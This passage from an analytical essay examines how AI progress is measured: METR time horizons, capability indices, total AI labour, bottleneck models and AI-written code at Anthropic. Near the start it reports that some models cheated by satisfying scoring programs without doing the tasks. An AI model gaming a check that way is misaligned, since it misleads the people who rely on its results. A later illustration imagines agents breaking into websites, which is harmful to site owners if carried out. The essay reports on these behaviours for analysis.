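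The noise matters much less over several years than over a few months. From GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, the horizon grew about 200-fold in 35 months, doubling every 4.6 months. Using either end of the Opus 4.6 interval changes this to 3.5 or 5.4 months. Over the six months from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6, the same interval allows a doubling time from six weeks to seven months. The chart is therefore strong evidence of fast growth since 2023 but weak evidence that growth sped up in early 2026.

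METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the Time Horizon 1.1 tasks. Cheating also makes horizons harder to measure, because models sometimes satisfy the scoring program without doing the task. METR's June 2026 post on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave a horizon of 11 hours, 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the runs in which the model cheated. At four months per doubling, the gap between the lowest and highest figures is about a year and a half of progress.

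The 80% horizon remains easier to measure because it falls among shorter tasks. The writer Ramez Naam puts it at four hours for Claude Mythos Preview, though in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* he is mainly concerned with whether such figures describe real work.

### How long is a task?

Errors in the human times affect the length of a horizon more than its growth. If every task took people twice as long as METR estimates, every horizon would double and the doubling time would stay the same. ErnestScribbler (2026) tested this in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* by carrying the uncertainty in human times through the whole calculation, using mostly AI-written code. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. But accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people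 would shift them by a factor of 2.3.

The trend could be biased if METR's best people tended to take the hardest tasks, because long tasks would then look shorter than they would for an average professional. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects more broadly that METR timed a very small sample of its own peers. METR had 558 human attempts at the original study's longer tasks, of which 286 succeeded.

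The measured length of a task depends heavily on who is timed, even among skilled people. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers of METR's own software to fix the same issues. METR therefore describes a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, though someone who already knows the project may need only a few minutes.

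### What a doubling is worth

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of length makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) tests this assumption on METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Its baseline is a version of METR's formula with one β for all systems, because this predicts better than fitting β separately for each system.

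Their Model 1 replaces the logarithm of length with a flexible curve f, which can rise steeply in some places and stay almost level in others:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β f(log₂ t)

Their Model 2 also gives every task its own hidden difficulty, scattered around the value that f predicts from the task's length. It allows related tasks to be unusually hard or easy together, and accounts for the similarity between repeated runs, which is large. If runs were independent, about 60% of the sets of runs by one system on one task would be all successes or all failures, but 83% were.

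Nguyen and Fithian checked the models by fitting them to four fifths of the task families and predicting results on the rest. Both models were more accurate than the baseline on all 12 measures. Much of the improvement came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. The new estimates for some of these systems fall outside METR's original 95% intervals.

This is because f is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, meaning that tasks at the two ends of that range are about equally hard for AI. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore takes much less improvement than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold jumps. Part of the rise from GPT-4 to o1 on METR's chart lies in this range, so a fairly small gain in ability could have looked like a large gain in task length.

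Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. When they plotted the abilities from Model 2 without converting them into minutes, the points almost coincided with METR's published line after a change of units. METR's chart may therefore show general ability on its tasks better than it shows task length. They also point out that f could be flat or steep beyond 30 hours. If it is flat there, a modest improvement in ability would make the horizon jump suddenly, which could be mistaken for the start of a fast takeoff.

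The link between human time and AI success can be much weaker outside software. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own finding that the two have a low correlation in video understanding, and a 2026 study that found human time had little predictive value across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all valuable work.

METR's next update was Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially. Models did worse on work that required judgement. When METR asked them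 to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Converting index points into doublings

Because few tasks are long enough, some analysts estimate recent horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index instead. Naam reports a rule of thumb that, among the models METR has tested, about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. This gives

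doubling time in months = 12 × 5 / (ECI points per year)

| Growth of the index | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|
| 8 points a year (the frontier before April 2024) | 7.5 months |
| 14 points a year (Epoch AI's estimate since late 2024) | 4.3 months |
| 15 points a year | 4.0 months |
| 16.4 points a year (OpenAI's internal version since August 2025) | 3.7 months |

The rule matches the change in METR's doubling time from about seven months to about four. Both metrics depend heavily on programming and cover many of the same models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent measurements would be.

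Using the rule beyond the measured range is riskier. Naam describes a chart in which Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's internal index to estimate that the best models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. That estimate assumes that each five-point gain still doubles task length beyond the range METR can measure. An error of five points in the index would double or halve the estimate.

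### Does the curve have to bend upwards?

Some forecasters think the straight line on METR's logarithmic chart can't continue up to human level. People can do tasks of any length if they have enough time, so a system that fully matched them would have an infinite time horizon, which an exponential curve never reaches. If AI reaches human level, successive doublings must at some point come faster and faster.

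This can happen even if the underlying progress doesn't speed up. For example, a system's log-odds of success on a one-minute task might stay at 4 while β, the penalty for each doubling of task length, falls by 0.2 a year. Its log-odds on an eight-hour task would then rise by the same amount every year.

| Year | Penalty per doubling, β | Success on an 8-hour task | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
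| 0 | 1.0 | 0.7% | 16 minutes |
| 1 | 0.8 | 4% | 32 minutes |
| 2 | 0.6 | 21% | 1.7 hours |
| 3 | 0.4 | 61% | 17 hours |
| 4 | 0.2 | 90% | Over 8 work years |
| 5 | 0 | 98% | Infinite |

Between years 3 and 4 the horizon grows a thousandfold, while success on an eight-hour task rises from 61% to 90%. In year 5 the system still fails 2% of the time, but its failure rate no longer depends on the length of the task.

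The AI Futures Project built this reasoning into its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, which used a super-exponential curve for software tasks. Witkin quotes the group calling METR's test "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". Long-range forecasts depend greatly on the shape of the curve. If a 12-hour horizon doubles in four months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, ten doublings, to about six work years, take 26 months instead of the 40 they would take at a constant doubling time. The horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. But the first three doublings take 10.8 months instead of 12, a difference far too small to see in the current data.

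Early evidence seemed to count against the AI Futures curve. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, noted that GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes in August 2025. A commenter replied that the super-exponential curve in *AI 2027* required four hours by the end of that year, which seemed out of reach. Claude Mythos Preview reached four hours in early 2026, only a few months later than the curve required, although METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, which raised scores. This single result is weak support for the curve, because an ordinary exponential with a short doubling time could also fit it.

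METR's original paper found that an exponential fitted horizons from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola. Growth has been faster since then, but Epoch AI found that a single increase in the growth rate explains the data about as well as continuous acceleration. Continuous acceleration that begins only close to human level would also not appear in data on much weaker systems.

The premise that people have unlimited horizons is questionable, because METR's professionals succeeded in only about half of their attempts at the original study's longer tasks. By METR's method, a typical contractor would therefore have a finite horizon, and an AI with a finite horizon could match that contractor. The premise is more plausible for people who know the project, can ask colleagues for help and have no deadline, or for whole organisations. Matching them is a much higher standard, so a forecaster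 who uses it should expect AI to reach it later.

Ord objects that an infinite horizon, like an infinite time between failures, would show perfect reliability on one kind of task, not general ability. METR's tasks are a narrow selection. Witkin lists features of these tasks that METR acknowledges, including automatic scoring, no interaction with other agents and few penalties for mistakes. A system with an infinite horizon on such tasks might still be unable to run a business for a week.

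Ord's objection doesn't rule out the AI Futures Project's use of the metric. The project's takeoff period starts when AI fully automates software engineering, so a metric confined to software could still help to date the start. The disagreement is then about whether an AI that completes METR's tidy tasks can do engineers' actual jobs, and whether automating those jobs leads quickly to general ability.

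### Tasks inside OpenAI and Google

Data from AI companies allow a partial test of the first step. OpenAI published figures in September and November 2026 on how often its agents succeed at tasks that its own researchers assign, and Google DeepMind released a similar chart for one period. Naam calculates that the agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upwards because some failures could be due to unclear instructions, impossible tasks or faulty tools.

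Naam calculates that horizons estimated from the ECI are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's, and that the original *AI 2027* scenario was too high by a factor of more than 100. He concludes that the famous charts are wrong about real work and that the gap is growing.

The first two rows below are OpenAI's own numbers, taken from the Russian report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The other rows are rough estimates from fitting METR's formula to just those two rates, using the middle of each range as the task length.

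| | March 2026 | Latest figures, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The estimate for autumn agrees with Naam's 16 minutes, but the match may be luck, since the estimate is extrapolated far below the shortest tasks in the table. The 50% horizon more than doubled in about seven months, roughly in line with a doubling every five months, while the 80% horizon barely moved, so agents got much better at long tasks without becoming dependable on short ones. Naam uses the 80% horizon to claim that progress inside OpenAI was far slower than the forecasts. The 50% horizon shows faster progress.

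Differences in how tasks are timed could explain much of the gap in level. METR measures how long a task takes a contractor new to the project, while a time estimate for an employee's real task may be based on someone who knows the project well. If the contractor would take 5 to 18 times as long, as in METR's comparison, 16 minutes at OpenAI corresponds to between 80 minutes and nearly five hours on METR's scale. That range includes the four hours measured for Claude Mythos Preview, but not the nearly nine hours implied by Naam's 33-fold gap. Stricter marking probably explains some of the remainder, because METR has found that performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests.

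A constant gap would matter far less for takeoff than slower growth. If the horizon doubles every four months, a 33-fold gap is a lag of about 20 months. But if the 80% horizon kept growing as slowly as in the rough estimate above, it would take almost eight years to go from 16 minutes to eight hours.

The main reason to doubt such slow growth is that, as OpenAI warns, its researchers may have assigned different work as the agents improved. Its agents succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs but only 25% of jobs writing code to run and serve models. If jobs were split evenly between these two kinds, the overall success rate would be 52%. If the share of coding jobs then rose to three quarters, the rate would fall to 38.5% with no change in the agents. The rate can also rise with no change in the agents if researchers keep for themselves the jobs they expect an agent to fail. OpenAI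 could measure improvement in the agents alone by running each new model on a fixed sample of the jobs its researchers assigned in March.

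## The best system against the total amount of AI work

Time horizons, benchmark scores and capability indices describe what one AI system can do, so they stay the same whether a company runs ten copies of that system or ten million. Total AI labour, the cognitive work that all running systems do, also depends on how many copies run and how fast each one works. It can grow a lot in a year when the best system hardly improves.

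### Speed, numbers and quality

*Superintelligence 5*, another reading-group summary, describes the three forms of superintelligence in Bostrom's book. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and is especially good at tasks that break into parallel parts. It can be improved by adding more intellects or organizing them better. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that people in practice can't.

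A company could have AI systems that are numerous, fast and highly capable all at once. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that by the end of 2027 a leading developer could run about a million superintelligent systems at 50 times human thinking speed, using 6% of its computing power. Multiplying the number of systems by their speed gives as much thinking as 50 million copies at human speed, but that total doesn't measure how good the thinking is.

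### How total labour grows

The basic accounting is

L = C × A

where L is total AI labour, C is the computing power available for running AI, and A is the work done per unit of computing power. (Effective compute uses a similar product for training.) As an illustration, suppose that in one year C triples and A rises tenfold. L then grows 30-fold, and a developer that could run 100,000 copies of a system can now run three million. Each copy is exactly as able as before.

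The best evidence on A comes from prices. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) multiplied the cheapest available prices for models between April 2024 and November 2025 by the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark. Among the most cost-efficient models, the cost of reaching a given score fell roughly five- to tenfold a year on tests of science, mathematics and programming. Price per token alone would have been a worse guide because reasoning models write many more tokens per answer.

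Cheaper chips and fiercer competition account for part of the fall. To remove their effect, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models, which probably carry small markups because any provider can run them, and divided out the decline in hardware prices. That left about a threefold gain a year from better algorithms. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* gives a similar figure, with the number of models that fit on a fixed set of chips growing more than threefold a year over five years. The rate varies with the level of ability, however. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, the cost of reaching the highest range of scores fell 31-fold a year, while the cost of reaching the lowest fell only 1.7-fold.

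*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research group Forethought, estimates that the "AI population" could grow about 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows about 4% a year. It multiplies a tenfold annual gain in efficiency by a 2.5-fold increase in the computing power available to run models. The tenfold figure is based partly on a 500-fold fall in the price of a model better than GPT-3.5 in under three years. Some of that fall probably reflects cheaper hardware, so multiplying by the growth in computing power may count the hardware twice. Replacing the tenfold figure with the threefold annual gain from algorithms gives growth of 7.5-fold a year. If AI did the work of 100,000 researchers today, it would match the world's roughly ten million human researchers in 17 months at the higher rate and 27 months at the lower one.

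Converting AI copies into workers adds another uncertainty. In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, published by Epoch AI, Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power for tens of millions of digital workers. They divide the tokens that AI systems process in a day by the number a person effectively processes while reading, thinking and writing. The estimate applies only to the narrow set of tasks that AI can already do, so the number of digital workers could rise tenfold without AI becoming able to do any new jobs.

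The best AI abilities are getting more expensive to run, even though the cost of any given ability is falling. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running frontier models on benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year because the models were bigger and reasoned for longer. At a fixed cost, scores on GPQA Diamond improved about half as fast as they did without a cost limit. A chart of the best scores therefore reflects both better technology and higher spending per answer, which reduces the number of copies a developer can afford to run.

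### When trying again is enough

Extra copies can replace a better system most easily when a task allows many attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, then

chance of at least one success in *n* attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^n

The table applies this to an illustrative benchmark with four equal groups of problems.

| Attempts per problem | Group with p = 50% | Group with p = 5% | Group with p = 0.5% | Group with p = 0 | Whole benchmark |
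|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5% | 0.5% | 0% | 14% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 40% | 5% | 0% | 36% |
| 100 | 100% | 99% | 39% | 0% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 99% | 0% | 75% |

A thousand attempts raise the score from 14% to 75%, but more attempts will not raise it further, because the system never solves the last group. Fogelson and colleagues describe a similar flattening in experiments with real models. The share of problems solved roughly follows ln(share) = a × n^b, where *n* is the number of attempts and *a* and *b* are negative, so multiplying the number of attempts by the same factor eventually adds less each time. They note that the exact shape may depend on how a benchmark mixes easy and hard problems.

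The table also assumes that somebody can recognize a correct answer. Suppose a checking program approves every correct answer but also 1% of wrong ones. A thousand attempts at a problem with p = 0.5% would produce about five correct answers and ten wrong ones that pass the check, so two thirds of the approved answers would be wrong. For a weaker system with p = 0.01%, 99% of approved answers would be wrong. The checker's accuracy therefore limits how far extra attempts can make up for lower ability.

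Computer intrusion fits these conditions well, since an attacker usually knows when an attempt has worked, and Fogelson and colleagues point out that there may be no upper limit on how many targets an attacker can reach. Suppose an agent tries to break into ten websites a day and succeeds 1% of the time. One copy would break into a site about every ten days, while a thousand copies would break into about 100 a day. A score for a single agent would be the same in both cases.

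### Many researchers at once

Research is harder to divide up, because people working at the same time duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate. Growth models that follow the economist Charles Jones represent this with an exponent λ, which is at most 1:

rate of progress ∝ L^λ

If λ is 0.5, for example, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by 41%, and a hundredfold increase speeds it up tenfold.

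The penalty applies to working in parallel, so it matters whether extra labour comes from more copies or faster ones. AI 2027 describes a million copies running at 50 times human speed, which gives the same L as 50 million copies at human speed. If λ is 0.5 and everything the researchers need also runs 50 times faster, the million fast copies make progress about seven times as quickly as the 50 million slower ones.

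Experiments rarely speed up that much. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that computing power for experiments already limits AI research, and that every copy of an AI researcher uses some of it. It concludes that a laboratory should run no copies if their ideas are no better than those of the best human researchers. This seems too strong, because copies with ordinary ideas could still make experiments use less computing power or get more out of the results. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes the related argument that, in science generally, scarce experiments make it worth putting a vast amount of thought into designing each one and analysing its data.

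### Problems that need a better mind

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects to treating research labour as a single quantity. Doing so implies that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one, but Tadepalli finds it implausible that any number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

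A better mind is more than a faster one. Even if a person with enough time and paper can carry out any computation a machine can, they would have to know which one to carry out. A crowd of students could follow Radford's instructions without being able to think of them, and if one student did have the right idea, the others might not recognize it.

Tadepalli's model keeps quality and quantity apart by dividing AI research into tasks. AI can do a share α of them, and only humans can do the rest. As in Davidson's model, the remaining human tasks limit progress even when AI labour is unlimited. Research capacity can't exceed

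human researchers / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

where σ measures how easily work on one task substitutes for work on another. Tadepalli's central value for σ is 0.61. The table uses it to calculate research capacity as a multiple of what the human researchers would achieve alone.

| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour 10 times human labour | AI labour 1,000 times human labour | Unlimited AI labour |
|---|---|---|---|
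| 50% | 4.3 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 11 | 207 | 367 |
| 99% | 11 | 959 | About 134,000 |

When AI can do half the tasks, a hundredfold increase in AI labour raises research capacity by only about a third, because people still have to do the other half. The constraint is then the AI's ability. But if AI labour is only ten times human labour, raising the share of tasks AI can do from 90% to 99% adds almost nothing, because there aren't enough copies of the AI to do the extra tasks well.

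The model measures ability by the range of tasks AI can do. If AI becomes far better than any human at choosing research directions, Tadepalli counts this as more labour on that task. This again assumes that many ordinary researchers equal one brilliant one. Tadepalli acknowledges this but considers the assumption more acceptable for a single task than for research as a whole. The assumption is least convincing for tasks that depend on judgement, where a brilliant researcher may be most valuable.

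### Total labour at human level

Steady growth in AI labour can look like a sudden acceleration when it is added to human labour. In the next table, human research effort starts at 100 and grows 4% a year, while AI effort starts at 0.2 and grows 25-fold a year. The starting values are illustrative.

| Year | Human effort | AI effort | Total | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.2 | 100.2 | |
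| 1 | 104 | 5 | 109 | 1.09-fold |
| 2 | 108 | 125 | 233 | 2.1-fold |
| 3 | 112 | 3,125 | 3,237 | 14-fold |

AI effort grows at the same rate throughout, but the combined total of human and AI effort barely changes until AI effort nearly matches human effort. This calculation assumes AI can replace human effort one for one. If people must still do some tasks, the useful total grows much more slowly, as in Tadepalli's model.

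Total labour can also rise suddenly because copying software takes much less time than training people. Suppose a small improvement makes an AI accountant reliable enough to work without supervision. A company with enough spare computing power for a million copies could add a million accountants within days, even though the AI is only slightly more capable than before. *Counting AGIs* collects earlier guesses about the size of such a workforce. Davidson spoke of running three million copies of GPT-5 in parallel, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, author of the essay *Situational Awareness*, suggested perhaps 100 million human-equivalents once AI reaches human level.

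These guesses assume that the first human-level system is cheap to run. Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy distinguishes AI that can readily perform a task from AI that can readily automate it. Automating a task also requires running enough copies of the AI to replace everyone who does it.

If human-level work is expensive at first, the quality of the best system will rise much faster than the total amount of AI work. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model at a high setting on the ARC-AGI puzzles, according to Gundlach and colleagues. If a system matched a top researcher only when it used 10,000 times as much computing power as an ordinary AI worker, the computing power for a million ordinary workers would support just 100 copies of that system. A chart of the best system would show that AI had reached human level, while total labour would hardly have changed.

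If the cost of that ability fell tenfold a year, the same budget would support a million of these researchers after four years. If it fell 31-fold a year, the rate for the highest scores on GPQA Diamond, reaching a million would take about 2.7 years. The best system would probably have improved in the meantime. A developer could then have a million human-level researchers alongside a few much better ones, so a government that waited for mass automation before responding might already face a superhuman system.

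### An explosion of labour

Many economic models of AI that improves itself are about growth in L. Ord explains how they work using Jones's equation:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here A is the efficiency of AI, δ is the productivity of each researcher, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find. If AI does all the research, L = C × A, and substituting this gives

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

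With computing power fixed, growth is faster than exponential whenever λ is greater than β. More efficient AI means more AI researchers, who make AI more efficient still. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, the exponent on A is 1.2 and efficiency reaches infinity in finite time. If β is 0.8 instead, the exponent is 0.8 and growth is slower than exponential.

The AI researchers in such a model are only as able as human ones, however many there are. When efficiency becomes infinite, the model contains unlimited human-level labour but no superhuman mind. Ord therefore calls this a labour explosion and says the intelligence explosion itself still needs a model. He regards a labour explosion as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself more intelligent. He also doubts that unlimited computing power would let current systems excel at everything. Much recent progress has come from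 training on automatically scored tasks, and performance may level off where nobody can reliably score the answers.

Tadepalli's model partly fills this gap, because it requires both the number of AI researchers and the range of tasks they can do to grow quickly enough. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons to estimate how quickly the range grows. If the lengths of research tasks follow a particular statistical pattern, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that only humans could do before.

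Acceleration sustains itself only if each doubling of cumulative research effort at least doubles both AI's efficiency and the ceiling that human-only tasks place on research capacity. On Tadepalli's central estimates, efficiency rises about 2.1-fold, barely enough, while the ceiling rises about 11-fold. Both conditions held in 49% of simulations with varied inputs. Tadepalli warns that the 49% figure is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the inputs come from sparse and noisy data. Efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80% of the simulations, which makes that finding firmer.

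In this model, the growth rate of efficiency accounts for 45% of the variation in whether an explosion occurs, more than all the other inputs together, so a forecaster would learn more from how quickly a fixed ability becomes cheaper to run than from another record score. However, the model leaves out the computing power that experiments need, so it can't show whether a large supply of capable AI researchers would have enough experiments to work on.

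## Research output

Research output measures what the work of AI systems achieves, whereas total AI labour measures how much work they do. Its natural unit is a multiple of the progress human researchers would make without AI. If a company's algorithms improve as much in one year as they would have in three years without AI, the multiple is three. Research output is a strong candidate for the vertical axis because AI research is how AI could speed up its own development. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) argues that forecasters mostly extrapolate what is easy to measure instead of how close AI is to doing AI research.

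Experts disagree about how much this matters. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* reports on a July 2025 workshop where some participants saw AI's role in research as a mundane extension of existing software tools. The report still calls automated AI research a potential source of major strategic surprise.

Nobody can observe the multiple directly, because nobody knows what the same researchers would have achieved without AI. Companies report activity instead, such as the amount of code AI writes. Before that code leads to a better model, someone has to review it, merge it into the company's software, run experiments with it, and find an improvement that still works in a full-size model. The gains from AI usually shrink over these steps.

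### From lines of code to finished software

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The figure counts lines that reached production and that Anthropic could attribute to Claude. The company's leaders have given figures of 90% or more, but those include scripts and experimental code.

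The share of code written by AI cannot exceed 100%, so growth is harder to see as the share nears that limit. At 80%, AI writes four lines for every line from another source. At 90% it writes nine, and at 95% it writes nineteen. The share can also rise without research going any faster, if AI only writes code that engineers would have typed just as quickly.

Lines of code per person have no upper limit, but the measure has other problems. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80% of that code, the remaining lines would still be 1.6 times the 2024 amount, even though engineers now do less of the typing. Anthropic's attribution has gaps, and some of the remaining lines come from other automatic tools. The company says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

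*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) provides the best evidence on the later steps. It covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for sharing and managing code. The study matches each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because many developers who appear not to use AI now use it privately. The table gives the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

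| Measure | Level after adoption, relative to no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

A chart of commits would show a 180% gain, and a chart of releases would show 30%. Demirer and colleagues explain the difference by the human work needed at each stage. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. As an illustration, if the two have equal weight at some stage, then

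output = (½ × AI output⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

where both inputs start at 1. Doubling the AI output raises the total by 21%, and making it unlimited raises the total by only 26%.

The gains shrink again when software reaches its users. Demirer and colleagues found more new applications across four large marketplaces, but total use of new applications in their first three months didn't rise. The new applications may be worse, or users may need time to find them. Release counts could also understate the benefit if developers now put more into each release. The data also leave out software that companies build for internal use, where most AI research happens.

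The figures for Anthropic shrink in a similar way from code output to model improvement. Its engineers merge eight times as much code, its researchers estimate that they produce about four times as much work, and METR later estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. These figures cover different months and groups of staff, so the ratios between them are only suggestive.

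### The last tasks to be automated

Computer scientists have a formula for this kind of bottleneck, called Amdahl's law. If AI makes a share *s* of a project *k* times faster and the rest takes as long as before, then

speed-up = 1/((1 − s) + s/k)

Suppose AI does 80% of a project ten times faster. That part now takes 8% of the original time and the rest, which humans do, still takes 20%, so the whole project goes 1/0.28 = 3.6 times faster. Human work rises from a fifth of the total time to more than two thirds. At Anthropic, human review of code already became a bottleneck once Claude was writing so much of it.

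The next table applies the formula to an illustrative project that takes people 100 days.

| Share automated | Speed-up if AI is 10 times faster | Speed-up if AI is 100 times faster | Days needed if AI is 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| 20% | 1.2 | 1.2 | 80 |
| 40% | 1.6 | 1.7 | 60 |
| 60% | 2.2 | 2.5 | 41 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 21 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 11 |
| 100% | 10 | 100 | 1 |

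If the automated share of research rises by ten percentage points a year and AI does that work 100 times faster than people, research is about nine times faster after nine years and 100 times faster after ten. Even if AI is only ten times faster, more than half of the total gain comes from automating the last tenth of the work. Research output therefore surges late even though automation rises steadily and there is no breakthrough in the final year.

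The surge depends partly on the scale, since the number of days needed falls by the same 9.9 every year. But the speed-up is more relevant to takeoff than the number of days saved. A laboratory that finishes a project in one day instead of eleven can complete eleven times as many projects in the same period, and each can build on the one before.

The surge may also come late or not at all. The last tasks are probably last because they are hard to automate. If automation stalled at 95%, the speed-up would stay near 17. Some steps, such as waiting for a large training run, can't go faster with a fixed amount of hardware. If these steps take up 5% of the original time, the speed-up can't exceed 20.

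Amdahl's law is also stricter than many economic models because it assumes researchers can't replace a slow kind of work with a fast one. In practice, they might run many quick experiments instead of thinking for a week about which one to run. Tadepalli's formula allows for this. When AI can do 90% of tasks and its labour is unlimited, Tadepalli's central estimate of substitution gives a 367-fold rise in research capacity. The elasticity of 0.25 from the GitHub study gives only about a 22-fold rise, and no substitution at all gives a tenfold rise. The GitHub figure comes from ordinary software development and may not apply to AI research. Forecasts of the surge still depend heavily on the elasticity of substitution, which nobody has measured well.

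Anthropic thinks the hardest part of research to automate is judgement, such as choosing problems and recognising dead ends. It tested its models on 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had proposed the better next step. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of these comparisons in November 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. But on another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20%.

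### How much research Claude leads

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research and development is done by AI. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI isn't involved, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. In *AI is now building AI*, Raj explains the most important levels in between, AL3 and AL4. At AL3, AI "collaborates" by doing large chunks of work under close direction. At AL4, it "leads" by completing most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises.

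Claude led less than 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none of the measured areas was fully autonomous. Anthropic's own models rated the work, so a change in how they rate it could look like a change in how the company works.

The "leads" figure also depends on a cutoff. At least 64% of the work was at AL3 in August, and a modest improvement in reliability could move much of it to AL4 at once. The index would then jump even though Claude had improved only a little. Benchmark scores can jump in the same way when only complete answers earn credit.

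Extrapolating such a short series is risky. If the share started at 1% and rose by 25 points in six months, another 25-point rise would bring it to 51% in February 2027, while repeating the gain in log-odds would bring it to 92%. Repeating the 26-fold growth would take it far above 100%. According to thezvi, Benjamin Todd extrapolates from Anthropic's data that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027, with near-full automation plausible by the end of that year.

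Using the 26% as the automated share in Amdahl's law would understate the speed-up, because AI also speeds up work it doesn't lead. If the percentages are shares of working time and Claude makes the work it leads ten times faster, that alone would speed up research by a factor of only 1.3. If the 64% at AL3 also went 1.7 times faster, the total speed-up would be about 2. Modest help with most of the work can therefore speed up research more than near-autonomy in a quarter of it.

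### The budget at which humans overtake AI

In July 2026, METR (2026) proposed a measure of the improvements that AI finds on its own. An agent's expenditure horizon is the budget at which the agent and a human would achieve the same improvement. The agent would achieve more than the human on a smaller budget and less on a larger one, because agents find easy improvements cheaply but run out of ideas sooner than people do. Running an agent twice doesn't double the gain, since the second run mostly finds the same improvements.

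METR tested the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on fixed hardware. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants set 82 records and cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR had said in April that such contests are useful because the task resembles real AI research and the long record shows roughly how much human effort progress takes.

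Two leading contestants estimated that six of their records, which together gave a 9.8% speed-up, had taken about 140 hours, or 14 hours per 1%. An AI model that read the code for all the records gave lower estimates, which METR raised to match the contestants' reports. METR settled on 16 hours per 1%, which costs $2,400 at $150 an hour, and rounded this to $2,500.

Six AI models then tried to improve on a record from March 2026, with up to $10,000 each for the model and its experiments. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 produced no improvement that held up on retesting, so their horizons were $0. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. The best, Claude Opus 4.8, made training about 1.5% faster. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes accounting for roughly 60% of this gain, and described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs". The maintainer rejected some of the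 rest because it was too closely fitted to the exact target loss.

The size of the horizon depends heavily on what METR assumes about people.

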